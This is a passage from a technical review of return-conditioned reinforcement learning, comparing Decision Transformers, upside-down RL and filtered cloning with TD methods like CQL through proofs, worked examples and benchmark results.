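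The equality depends on the episodes coming from the current policy, so on a fixed set of recordings it holds for the first step and then fails. In the two-action example, let p be the probability of the better action, controlled by a single number θ through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The better action appears in 75% of the original successes, so imitating them changes θ by 0.75 − p. The policy gradient, scaled in the same way, changes θ by 0.4p(1 − p)/(0.2 + 0.4p).

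| Current chance of the better action | Push from imitating the original successes | Push from the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 75% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 90% | −0.15 | 0.06 |

Imitation and the policy gradient match at the start, but imitation stops at 75% while the policy gradient continues towards 100%. Imitation would also pull a policy that had reached 90% back down. A Decision Transformer trains on fixed recordings for many steps, so its training is not a policy gradient method even when its labels are only success and failure.

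Russo reverses the critics' comparison by treating REINFORCE as the special case of success imitation in which the agent replaces its data after every step. A policy gradient method has to correct for old episodes having come from an earlier policy before it can reuse them. Imitation can keep training on old successes without this correction, since they define its target. That reuse matters because collecting and scoring new episodes often takes far more resources than extra training.

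Critics can answer that even one pass over fixed data produces a better policy, and that the improvement came from the success labels. This is true of a policy trained only on successes, but a Decision Transformer also learns from failures, labelled as failures. If the operator conditions the two-action agent on failure, the same formula gives the better action a probability of 0.5 × 0.4/0.6, or one third, and the success rate falls to 0.33. The weak claim therefore still holds for a Decision Transformer, because its training does not favour higher returns.

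### Graded returns

The match with policy gradients also fails when returns have more than two levels. A policy gradient weights an action by the size of the return that followed it, whereas conditioning weights the action by how often it led to exactly the requested return, which may be a poor one. A robot that receives a request for 5 moves away from the charger because that action led to a return of 5 in its record. Requesting a higher return doesn't always fix the mismatch, because a very high return may have been luck.

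Russo restores the match by changing the training. Returns are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each episode is labelled a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return, so an episode with a return of 0.7 has a 70% chance of counting as a success. The expected number of successes is then proportional to the total return, so imitating the successful episodes improves the original objective, and the theorem applies again.

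In practice, trainers more often set a threshold and imitate every episode whose return exceeds it. This can speed up learning by separating better actions from worse ones more sharply. In one of Russo's examples, an agent chooses at random among 100 actions. The best action's returns average 0.9 and are seldom far from that. The other 99 actions average 0.5, with returns mostly near 0 or 1. One round of random labelling raises the probability of choosing the best action from 1% to 1.8%, while one round with a threshold of 0.8 raises it to about 3%.

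Whether a threshold helps depends on two factors. The first is the square root of the ratio of the two action-influences, and the second is the correlation between the actions' true values and their chances of passing the threshold. The gain from the threshold's first action, relative to random labelling, has been proved to equal the product of these factors. A threshold that doubles the square root but has a correlation of 0.4 achieves only 80% of the gain. If the correlation is negative, imitation makes the agent worse.

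### The limit on learning from a fixed record

A Decision Transformer carries out only the first round shown in the two-action table, because it collects no new episodes. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that one round is enough to reach the best possible return when actions have fixed results, the policy that produced the data has some chance of earning that return, and the operator requests exactly that return.

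If no recorded episode earned the requested return, the agent has no example to imitate. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, point out that the usual procedure starts from a return in the record and subtracts each reward received, which limits the agent to returns that some recorded episode earned. Its policy can do better than the average episode, as on the Key-to-Door puzzle, but not better than the best one. In their small example, the three recorded episodes have returns of 80, 81 and 75. Ordinary return conditioning can reach at most 81, although combining actions from different episodes would earn more.

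Liu and colleagues drop the usual rule of subtracting each reward from the requested return. Instead, the agent requests the highest return-to-go recorded from its present state at each step. They prove that this does at least as well as any request that follows the usual rule, and they learn the highest return by supervised learning, without TD. The result is plausible where an action always has the same outcome in a given state. Where chance plays a part, the highest recorded return may come from a lucky outcome of a bad gamble, and requesting it at every step could do worse than requesting a modest return. The method also reintroduces a form of maximisation, because the agent must choose the largest available return at every step.

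### What happens when the agent repeats the process

With new data in every round, the two-action agent comes ever closer to always choosing the better action. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. Reward-weighted regression, which goes back to Dayan and Hinton (1997), imitates all of the agent's episodes but weights each action by the return that followed. The update is still π₀ × Q/V, but Q and V are now expected returns instead of chances of success. Repeating it leads to the best possible policy, and with finitely many states and actions, the remaining error shrinks at least as fast as a geometric sequence.

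The proof requires positive rewards, so a trainer may first have to add a constant to all of them. This does not change which policy is best, but it slows learning. If both actions in the example earned an extra 1, their values would be 1.2 and 1.6, and one round would raise the better action's share from 50% to only 57%. Štrupl and colleagues show that some other ways of making rewards positive can change which policy is best, although earlier researchers had thought them harmless.

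Their proof also assumes that updates are exact, not approximated by a network. With few trials, an agent can stop trying a good action by chance. If the two-action agent tries each action five times, there is a 0.7% chance that only the worse one succeeds. An agent that copied those successes exactly would never try the better action again. Russo lists this lack of forced exploration among the open problems with repeatedly imitating successes.

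Upside-down reinforcement learning is further complicated because the agent learns many commands at once from relabelled episodes. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives a very simple case in which this goes wrong. An agent makes one move and ends in state 0 or state 1. One action leads to state 0 with probability 0.6 and to state 1 with probability 0.4, and the other action reverses these probabilities. Half the commands are to reach state 0 and half are to reach state 1.

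The best policy always picks the matching action and fulfils 60% of its commands. Suppose the agent starts by choosing actions at random. Among the episodes that ended in state 1, 60% began with the matching action, so the agent learns to pick that action 60% of the time when the command is state 1. It then fulfils 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of its commands. In the next round it still takes each action equally often overall, because its preferences under the two commands cancel out. The relabelled data therefore have the same proportions as before, and the agent stays at 52%.

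An agent that starts with the best policy fares no better, as one round of training lowers its success rate from 60% to 52%. Štrupl and colleagues trace the fault to the pooling of episodes from all commands, which averages away what the agent had learned about each one. More data or more rounds do not help. (The paper's title speaks of divergence, but in this example the policy settles down in the wrong place.)

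The fault disappears if the agent trains only on episodes that fulfilled their original command. In the same example, the share of matching actions then rises from 50% to 60%, 69% and 77%, and continues towards 100%. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that this restricted version is the same algorithm as reward-weighted regression, with a reward of 1 for fulfilling the command. However, the agent learns more slowly because it throws away the other episodes.

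They also show that keeping only the best episodes, as the working version of upside-down learning did in 2019, can have the same effect. If returns are only 0 or 1 and each training example runs to the end of its episode, the store gradually fills with episodes in which the agent was asked for a return of 1 and achieved it. The practical additions that steered the method towards high returns then turn it into a reward-maximising algorithm. This supports the critics' view of the repeated, online form of the method.

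Pooling does no harm when the environment is deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues prove that if the first policy tries every action and each action has a fixed result, one round of training is enough for the agent to fulfil with certainty every achievable command it meets. The agent learns to follow commands rather than to maximise return, so if commanded to earn 5, it will earn 5 even where 7 is possible.

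Imitating successful episodes also works well when actions have nearly predictable results. If each action in the two-state example reached its own state with probability 0.99, the agent would settle at a success rate of 98.02%, against a best possible 99%. The 2025 analysis proves that slight randomness causes only a small loss after any finite number of rounds. Extending this result to unlimited rounds requires extra conditions, such as a single best policy, or a modified algorithm that mixes some random choice into every new policy. The modified algorithm closely resembles the Online Decision Transformer, a later design that continues to train on new episodes. All these proofs assume finitely many states and actions and unlimited data.

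## When asking for a high return gives bad behaviour

Return conditioning works well when actions have nearly fixed results and the training data contains an episode worth imitating. If either condition fails, asking for a high return can produce worse behaviour than asking for a modest one, and more data does not always help.

### High returns that came from luck

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise, so it averages 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. In a thousand random trials, the agent would gamble about 500 times and win about 50 of those gambles. Only these wins have a return of 10, so a network trained on the trials to predict the action from the return learns to predict gambling whenever the return is 10. If the operator requests 10, the agent gambles every time and averages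 −8.

The prediction is accurate, because every agent that earned 10 gambled. But the 450 losing gambles are labelled −10, so they do not make gambling a less likely prediction when the requested return is 10. A value-function method averages the returns from each action, gets −8 for the gamble and 1 for the safe action, and chooses the safe action.

The operator of this agent could avoid the loss by requesting 1. That remedy fails in a slightly larger game from *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022). One of its three actions always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One gamble returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data policy chose at random, two thirds of the episodes that earned 1 came from the safe action and one third from this gamble. An agent asked for 1 copies these proportions and averages ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) =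 −0.17. A Decision Transformer trained on 100,000 steps averaged at most −0.02 on any request tried. CQL, the TD method from the 2021 comparisons, reached 1.0.

Paster and colleagues also prove when a request will succeed. They assume that the policy matches the recorded actions exactly and that some recorded episodes had the requested outcome. The agent then reliably achieves the outcome if and only if, at every step,

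P(next state | history, action, outcome) = P(next state | history, action)

The condition requires that knowing an episode's return doesn't change the odds of what the environment did during it. A gamble wins 10% of the time over all episodes but 100% of the time in episodes that returned 10, so a request for 10 fails the condition. A request for 1 in the two-action example meets it, because only the safe action returns 1 and it always does.

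Sometimes no requested return gives good behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider a choice between two levers that each give a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose the better lever gives 1 on 90% of pulls, but the data policy pulls it in only 10% of episodes. The other lever gives 1 on 10% of pulls and is pulled in the remaining 90% of episodes. In 1,000 episodes, each lever then produces 90 successes, so an agent asked for 1 pulls them equally often and averages 0.5. This is better than the data policy's 0.18 but well short of the 0.9 from always pulling the better lever. Asking for 0 is much worse, because 810 of the 820 failures came from the worse lever.

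Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues ran this test in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) with 1,000 recorded pulls and several payout rates. At every rate, the return-conditioned policy chose the levers equally often, and so did a policy cloned from only the successful pulls.

These failures did not show up in the 2021 results because the standard tests involve little randomness. The simulated walking robots are deterministic, and Atari games are nearly deterministic. Paster and colleagues therefore built a test from 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles while new ones appear at random. Their version gives a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. A Decision Transformer succeeded in about 57% of games, and it did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of that data.

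### Good parts of different episodes

The next failure can occur without any chance at all. Suppose the record contains three episodes:

| Episode | What happened | Return-to-go at A | Return-to-go at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From A, right, earning 1 | 1 | – |
| 2 | From A, left to B, then stop, earning 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | From C to B, then forward, earning 10 | – | 10 |

The best plan from A is to go left to B and then forward, for a return of 10. No recorded episode contains the whole plan, but each half appears in the record. Stitching means combining parts of different episodes into behaviour better than any one of them.

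Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of actions, can do this. It corrects the estimate for an action towards the reward plus the highest estimate in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

At B, the estimate for going forward settles at 10 and the estimate for stopping settles at 0. Going left from A earns nothing immediately but leads to B, so its estimate settles at 0 + 10 = 10. The estimate for going right is 1, so the agent goes left. The update treats each step separately, so the good outcome of episode 3 can raise the estimate for a move in episode 2.

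Return conditioning labels each move with the reward that followed in the same episode. Going left from A has the label 0 and going right has the label 1, so the agent goes right when asked for 1. When asked for 0, it goes left to B, where the target is still 0, and stops. For the agent to earn 10, the operator would have to request 0 at A and then raise the request to 10 at B, which breaks the rule that the target changes only by the reward received.

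A Decision Transformer has a further problem because its input includes the history. Even if the operator raised the request at B, the only recorded episode that reached B from A stopped there, and the episode that went forward has a different history. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this failure can persist with unlimited data. In their similar example, one process produces all the episodes from the first starting point and another produces all those from the second, so the best combination never occurs. If a single policy had produced every episode and sometimes went forward from B, a large enough record would contain the whole plan.

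A neural network might still extrapolate correctly to a request for 10 at A. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a simulated dot that has to move around a wall to reach a goal. In the easier record, some episodes went up from the start, and others went from the left side to the goal. A simple return-conditioned network that took only the current state and target did almost as well as the TD methods. A Decision Transformer failed completely because it kept reproducing the recorded paths from the start to the top.

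The harder record added episodes that went right from the start. The simple network now failed too, doing no better than cloning the best episodes. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common behaviour until it reached a useful place, not because the high requested return guided it there. One of the two TD-based methods also struggled on this record, so using a TD method does not guarantee stitching in practice.

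Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, tested stitching by deleting the best episodes from a record of the Hopper walking robot. CQL generally scored higher than the best remaining episode, but the Decision Transformer never did.

### Returns missing from the record

For a requested return that no episode earned, the Bayes formula of the previous section divides by zero. The network still gives an action, but its behaviour then depends on how it extrapolates, and the test with the dot shows that it may just fall back on common behaviour. Brandfonbrener and colleagues state three conditions under which a request is safe:

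- Near-deterministic dynamics: each action gives one particular reward and next state with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Coverage of the requested return: from every starting state, the data policy earns that return with probability at least α.
- A consistent target: after each step, the target falls by exactly the reward received.

For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and with unlimited data and an exact fit, they prove that

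requested return − expected return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

In a ten-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.001 × 12 × 100 = 1.2, out of a possible return of 10. If only one episode in a thousand earned the requested return (α = 0.001), the bound would rise to about 100, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The ratio ε/α shows why near-determinism and coverage depend on each other. Suppose one action always returns 0.99, while another returns 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. The environment is within 1% of deterministic, yet a request for 1 always leads to the second action, because the only examples of that return are the action's rare lucky outcomes. The average return is then 0.01. If every action has a fixed result, ε and the bound are both 0, which is the deterministic result from the previous section.

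When data is limited, coverage can be a serious problem even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example that amounts to a choice between two rooms. In the better room, one action gives a reward of 1 each time, but the policy that collected the data takes it with probability 0.1. In the worse room, one action gives a reward of 0.5 each time, and the same policy takes it with probability 0.5. Any other action ends the rewards.

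A return of 3 requires three good choices in the better room, with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, or six in the worse one, with probability 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016. An agent asked for a return of 3 therefore mostly goes to the worse room. It favours the better room only when asked for a return too high for the worse one, and such a return occurs in fewer than one in ten billion 20-step episodes. A TD method needs only enough examples of the individual moves.

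The same effect appeared in a simulation where a dot received a reward of 1 for each step in a central goal and lost 1 for each step in a ring around it. The training data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. Walks that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so very few had a positive return. The return-conditioned methods never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, although one TD method still did better.

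The third condition, a consistent target, requires the reward already earned plus the remaining target to equal the original request. If an agent asked for 5 earns 2 and keeps a target of 5, it is now imitating episodes that total 7, and the proof no longer guarantees what it will earn. But the same condition rules out stitching, because it prevents the target from jumping from 0 to 10 at B.

The analysis of TD learning that Brandfonbrener and colleagues use for comparison also makes two assumptions. The data must cover the best policy's states and actions, and the network must be able to closely represent the corrected version of any estimate it can produce. The second assumption is hard to check, and TD methods are often unstable in practice. However, they do not need a deterministic environment or a well-chosen target return.

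### Repairs that average out luck

Paster and colleagues' remedy, called ESPER, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. A clustering network assigns the recorded episodes to groups, and another network predicts each next state partly from the group label. Training adjusts the groups so that their labels help to predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses, which stops the groups from separating lucky episodes from unlucky ones.

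A third network learns the average return for each group, and a Decision Transformer trains with these averages as its labels. In the two-action example, winning and losing gambles both get the label −8 and safe episodes get 1, so the better action now has the higher label.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
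| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The best possible average is 1 on each task, and each score is the mean of three training runs. The Connect Four opponent randomly fails to defend the rightmost column, so a poor strategy sometimes wins. The paper's text says the Decision Transformer could average no more than 0.2 in this game, but its table gives 0.80. ESPER scores higher than both figures. Its weak point is the clustering, which is sensitive to training settings and requires a reasonably accurate model of the environment.

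Yang and colleagues object that two very different behaviours may have the same average return, in which case a request for that average mixes them. Their method, Dichotomy of Control, gives the policy a learned summary of the episode's future, z, instead of a return. The summary may contain information about the agent's later actions but not about luck. They express this with mutual information (MI), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

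MI(rₜ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0 and MI(sₜ₊₁ ; z | history, sₜ, aₜ) = 0

Another network, V(z), learns the average return of the episodes that share each summary. To act, the program samples many summaries, picks the one with the highest V(z) and gives it to the policy. Yang and colleagues prove that V(z) equals the policy's actual average return if the constraints hold exactly, the data reflect the real environment and the networks fit without error.

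On the two levers, Dichotomy of Control found the best policy at every payout rate. Yang and colleagues also tested it on FrozenLake, a grid of slippery ice, using 100 episodes from a trained agent and replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, it did about as well as a Decision Transformer. With 70%, it performed reasonably well, while the Decision Transformer was hardly better than behaviour cloning. It also generally beat the Decision Transformer on walking tasks with added noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not solve stitching.

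### Repairs that use value estimates to guide the policy

Yamagata and colleagues deal with stitching by changing the labels before training. They train CQL on the record, then work backwards through each episode and replace the return-to-go wherever the learned value V is higher:

R̂ₜ₋₁ = rₜ₋₁ + max(R̂ₜ, V(sₜ))

In episode 2, the return-to-go at B was 0, but B's learned value is 10. The label for going left from A therefore becomes 0 + 10 = 10, so a request for 10 now sends the agent left. At B the agent still has to go forward, which requires the network to ignore the difference in history between episodes 2 and 3.

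On a six-by-six grid with only mediocre episodes in the record, relabelling raised the average return from 15.9 to 42.2, about the same as CQL's 40.0. The researchers also used mazes that test stitching, with a reward only at the goal and a score of 100 for an expert:

| Maze | Decision Transformer | With relabelling | With discounted relabelling | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 31.0 | 57.3 | 82.9 | 94.7 |
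| Medium | 8.2 | 13.3 | 48.5 | 41.8 |
| Large | 2.3 | 31.0 | 62.0 | 49.6 |

Discounting the returns the same way as CQL's values brought the scores close to or above CQL's, though the largest maze needed a different discount factor. Relabelling did not generally improve scores on the walking tasks. On one set of Walker recordings with delayed rewards, it lowered the score from 51.6 to 29.6 because CQL had overestimated the values. Relabelling depends on the quality of the TD estimates, though it still did far better than CQL when rewards were delayed.

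Relabelling does not correct for luck, because it can only raise labels. A winning gamble keeps its label of 10, so asking for 10 still leads to gambling.

A value estimate can also enter the policy's loss. In Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a network called the critic learns the mean μ and spread σ of the returns that followed each action. The Decision Transformer then trains with two terms, one for imitation and one that compares the requested return R with the critic's estimate for the action the policy proposes:

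L = (recorded action − proposed action)² + w × [ (R − μ) / σ ]²

The weight w grows during training, and another setting can increase the penalty when the expected return is below the request. In the gambling example with a request for 10, the critic's estimate is 1 for the safe action and −8 for the gamble. The safe action's estimate is closer to the request, but dividing by the spread reverses the preference. The gamble's returns have a spread of 6, so its term is (18/6)² = 9. The safe action always returns 1, so its spread is close to 0 and its term is far larger. An exact critic would therefore favour the gamble. On the two levers, where the spreads are equal, the method came close to the best possible result.

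On the nine standard combinations of walking robots and recordings, critic guidance raised the total score from 699.2 to 741.5. Most of the gain came from one set of Hopper recordings, where the score rose from 67.5 to 96.9. The Decoupled Decision Transformer, which only changes how the return enters the network, made almost the same gain on recordings of this kind without a critic, so the Hopper result is weak evidence that the task needs a value estimate. With delayed rewards, the total gain fell to 23.1 points.

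The paper presents these tasks as a test of stitching, but its critic learns from complete recorded returns instead of TD updates. In the A–B–C example, the only recorded return after a left move from A is 0, so an exact critic would value that move at 0. Any stitching on the walking tasks would have to come from the network generalising between similar states.

Liu and colleagues' 2025 method requests the highest recorded return-to-go at every step. It can learn this number with expectile regression, which penalises underestimates more than overestimates and so moves the estimates towards the top of the recorded range. An agent that reached B would request 10 and go forward. But at A the highest recorded return is 1, so the agent goes right and never reaches B.

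The basic version therefore stitches only when pursuing the best recorded return from the present state happens to lead towards a better opportunity. Liu and colleagues extend it to look several steps ahead and prove that, with enough steps, it can find the best policy the data support. To go left from A, this version has to connect the move to B with the return of 10 that another episode earned from there, as Q-learning does. Liu and colleagues report that it does better than the Decision Transformer on walking and maze tasks, and comparably to a leading value-based variant once they add TD-style components.

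The basic version is also vulnerable to luck. In the two-action example, it requests 10, gambles and averages −8.

Yang and Zhang's 2026 method, Q-guided alignment, uses the Q-function penalty described earlier and trains the Q-function together with the policy. They update the Q-function using the action the policy would take in the next state if given a higher target, so the estimates reflect better behaviour than the average in the record. At B, a higher target makes the policy go forward, and the value of that move, 10, passes back to the left move from A. They report competitive scores on the standard tasks. In a new HalfCheetah task, they could also make the same model run at different speeds by changing only the requested return.

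### Whether the repairs bring back a value estimate

Critics of return conditioning point out that most repairs bring back a learned value estimate. This claim can be checked against the two examples. The table assumes that each method learns exactly what it was designed to learn, without generalising between states, and that the operator requests the highest return the method allows.

| Repair | What it estimates | Uses TD? | Avoids the gamble? | Goes left at A? |
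|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPER | average return of a group of episodes | no | yes | no |
| Dichotomy of Control | average return for each summary z | no | yes | no |
| Relabelling by Q-learning | highest achievable value of a state | yes | no | yes |
| Critic guidance | average return after an action, and its spread | no | no | no |
| Highest recorded return, basic version | highest return seen from a state | no | no | no |
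| Q-guided alignment | value of an action | yes | yes | yes |

The observation is correct for every repair that avoids the gamble. It is impossible to tell from a single return whether the episode was lucky, so the method has to average over several episodes, and an average return is a value estimate. Even an operator who tries several requests and keeps the one with the best average result is estimating values by hand. Both repairs that make the agent go left at A use TD learning, because they have to pass information from one episode to another.

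However, training that uses a value estimate is not always reward-driven. ESPER and Dichotomy of Control use average returns to label or choose behaviours, but their policies learn only by imitation, so both methods still support the weak claim, that good behaviour can be learned without reward maximisation. Relabelling also trains its policy by imitation, but it takes its labels from CQL, which maximises reward. Critic guidance and Q-guided alignment include the value estimate in the policy's loss, so neither supports the weak claim.

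The basic method of Liu and colleagues is a partial exception. It estimates the highest recorded return instead of the expected one and uses no TD learning, but it fails on both examples. Removing the history from the input requires no estimate. This alone let the simple network succeed on the easier record with the dot, but not once the most common behaviour led away from the goal.

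## How the two approaches compare in experiments

Unlike the TD methods of 2021, the Decision Transformer took a return as part of its input and used a transformer as its network. The 2021 scores could not show how much each difference contributed. Later studies varied these one at a time, tried other kinds of recordings, and let agents collect new episodes.

### A plain network with a return label

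*RvS*, short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning" (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021), replaced the transformer with a plain two-layer network that takes only the current state and a desired outcome. The outcome is either a goal or the average reward over the rest of the episode. The table gives average scores over the three walking robots, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

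| Source of the recordings | Cloning of everything | Cloning of the best tenth | Plain network with return | Decision Transformer | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 10.1 |
| Half-trained agent | 56.9 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| That agent's training history | 26.9 | 59.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 | 77.1 |
| Half-trained agent and expert | 71.7 | 104.3 | 100.0 | 100.8 | 99.1 |

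Without the random recordings, the plain network averages 71.7 and the Decision Transformer 74.7. Most of the transformer's performance on these tasks therefore does not depend on attention or the episode's history. Cloning the best tenth averages 74.0, so using the return as an input has little advantage over using it to filter the data.

When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on a corrected version of the recordings, it averaged 80.6 on these nine combinations, compared with 63.9 in the 2021 paper. They left out CQL's published scores because those came from the older version and were no longer comparable. The Decision Transformer's scores came from the corrected version, so its lead in 2021 was probably due at least partly to the difference in data.

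Rerunning CQL did not always improve its scores. On mazes with a four-legged robot, its average fell from the published 50.6 to 11.4 in the rerun, and on a set of kitchen tasks it fell from 48.2 to 18.9. The same method can therefore look strong or weak depending on who runs it and with which settings.

On the maze and kitchen tasks, the choice between a return and a goal as the network's input mattered far more than the choice of network. The plain network averaged 25.6 on the mazes and 1.0 in the kitchen when it received a return, but 53.5 and 54.0 when it received a goal.

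The plain network also needed careful tuning. A larger network often helped, and so did dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, but dropout hurt performance on some tasks. In supervised learning, researchers normally choose such settings by prediction error on held-out examples, but Emmons and colleagues found this unreliable. In the kitchen environment, settings with almost the same error differed in return by a factor of up to 1.4.

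Emmons and colleagues also tuned the requested return for each task. On the Walker recordings that mix half-trained and expert episodes, a request for 100 gave a return of about 70, while a request for 110 gave about 105. The network could imitate either group of episodes but nothing in between. An operator who finds the right request by running trials and comparing their returns uses reward information that isn't in the recordings. Emmons and colleagues leave open how to choose the request without such trials.

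### One network for 41 games

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, tested whether return-conditioned learning improves with scale, as language models do. They trained one transformer with 200 million adjustable numbers on recordings of 41 Atari games. The 4.1 billion recorded steps came from the training histories of DQN agents, so they included beginners' play as well as expert play. The network reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for the recordings. (Both figures average the middle half of the games, which limits the effect of extreme scores.)

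Their version chooses its own target at every step. The network first predicts how likely each return is from the present situation. The program then draws a return from a distribution that favours high ones:

ln P′(R) = ln P(R | history) + κ (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low) + constant

P is the network's prediction, R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest returns allowed, and κ is 10. If the returns run from −20 to 100, a return of 100 gets e⁵, or about 148, times as much extra weight as a return of 40. The program therefore tends to request 100 unless the network predicts that it is at least 148 times less likely than 40. The operator doesn't have to guess a target for each game. The predicted distribution of returns serves as a value estimate, but the network learns it by ordinary prediction, and the preference for high returns is applied only when the agent acts.

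Lee and colleagues trained the same transformer without the return to isolate its effect. The version with the return did better in 31 of the 41 games. They also trained smaller networks, with 40 million parameters, on either all the episodes or the best tenth for each game. Filtering helped cloning, but the Decision Transformer did best when trained on all the episodes, and it then outperformed cloning trained on the best tenth.

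This is the best evidence for using the return as an input instead of a filter. In the 2021 Atari tests, filtering had probably left too little data. Here a tenth of the data is still about 400 million steps, so a shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for filtering's weaker results. Lee and colleagues suggest that poor play is more varied and teaches the network about the consequences of bad decisions.

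The comparison with CQL is harder to interpret because the models differed in architecture as well as learning method. CQL used a convolutional network, an older design for images. The Decision Transformer improved steadily with size, while CQL did not, and on new games the larger CQL networks did much worse. Lee and colleagues also trained each model only once because of the cost. Bhargava and colleagues cite a 2023 study, led by Aviral Kumar, in which CQL did better on imperfect Atari recordings with frequent rewards.

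Agents trained on a single game, including BCQ (an offline value-function method), still did better than the 41-game network. The experiment shows that return-conditioned agents can learn from a large, mixed dataset, but not that they beat reward-driven agents at Atari.

Lee and colleagues continued training on five games outside the training set, using 1% of each game's recordings. The Decision Transformer again did best of the methods they compared, so some of what it had learned from the other 41 games was useful in new ones.

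### Which recordings favour which method

Bhargava and colleagues varied the recordings more systematically. Besides the walking robots, they used Robomimic, a collection of episodes in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as lifting a cube or moving a can. Some episodes come from partly trained agents and others from people controlling the arm. In the table, the arm scores are success percentages. The tasks differ between rows, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

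| Recordings | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Walking, whole return at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Arm, machine-made, frequent rewards | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Arm, machine-made, reward only for success | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Arm, one skilled person | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
| Arm, least skilled people | 52.4 | 5.8 | 59.5 |

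Moving the reward to the end halved CQL's score on the walking tasks and hardly changed the Decision Transformer's, as in the 2021 experiments. With frequent rewards, CQL beat the Decision Transformer on the walking tasks but scored far below it on the arm tasks, so even frequent rewards do not reliably favour the value-function method.

Plain cloning did best on the human recordings, including those from the least skilled people. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that human demonstrations are good enough to copy directly and that 200 or 300 are too few for a Decision Transformer. On the machine-made recordings, which mix good and bad episodes, the Decision Transformer did much better than cloning. In the arm tests, the Decision Transformer took in only one step at a time, so its advantage there cannot have come from remembering earlier steps.

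The methods also differed in how much data they needed. When Bhargava and colleagues added walking episodes to the training data in order of return, starting with the best, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data and the Decision Transformer with about 20%. Adding lower-return episodes sometimes made CQL worse, but never the Decision Transformer. On Atari, five times as much data multiplied the Decision Transformer's average score by 2.5, but a larger network alone did not help.

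They also tested randomness by adding noise to the agents' actions. With moderate noise and recordings that included expert episodes, all three methods declined by similar amounts. With stronger noise and poorer recordings, CQL held up best. The noise was added only when the trained agents acted, so the recordings contained no lucky returns that could mislead a return-conditioned agent. This makes the test milder than the gambling games described earlier, and it measures how well an agent recovers from disturbances.

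### Filtered cloning as a rival

The cloning in that comparison copied every episode, good or bad. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the tests with delayed rewards and added filtered cloning, in which a plain network copies only selected episodes. They kept the 10% of episodes with the highest returns for the walking robots and only the successful episodes for the arm.

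On the walking tasks, filtered cloning averaged 78.2 and the Decision Transformer 75.4. Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of the nine sets of recordings, though on one by only 0.09 points. The gap between the averages is smaller than the reported spread of about 6 points in each, so the result is closer to a tie than to a clear win for filtered cloning. On the machine-made arm recordings, filtered cloning succeeded 89% of the time and the Decision Transformer 86%. Filtered cloning used about half as many parameters as the Decision Transformer and trained in about a third of the time.

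Omori and colleagues explain that when reward marks only success or failure, the return label just identifies which episodes were good, as a filter does. The two methods had also scored almost the same on the Key-to-Door puzzle in 2021.

They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered walking data, and its average fell from 75.4 to 72.9. This slightly suggests that the poorer episodes had been useful, but again the difference is within the spread. Lee and colleagues' Atari experiment gives stronger evidence, perhaps because learning to play from images requires more varied data than learning from a robot's joint positions and speeds.

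Omori and colleagues tested only delayed rewards, and their doubts about the Decision Transformer with frequent rewards come from earlier studies. Filtering by an episode's total return ignores when the rewards arrived, so filtered cloning would score the same 78.2 on their walking tasks with a reward at every step. In that condition, Bhargava and colleagues report 77.5 for the Decision Transformer and 83.6 for CQL. On these robots, the simple filter matches the Decision Transformer whether rewards are delayed or frequent, and CQL, a TD method, beats both when rewards are frequent.

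These results weaken the case for the Decision Transformer as a design, but not the weak claim, because filtered cloning does not maximise reward either. Filtered cloning does still need each episode's return to select what to copy.

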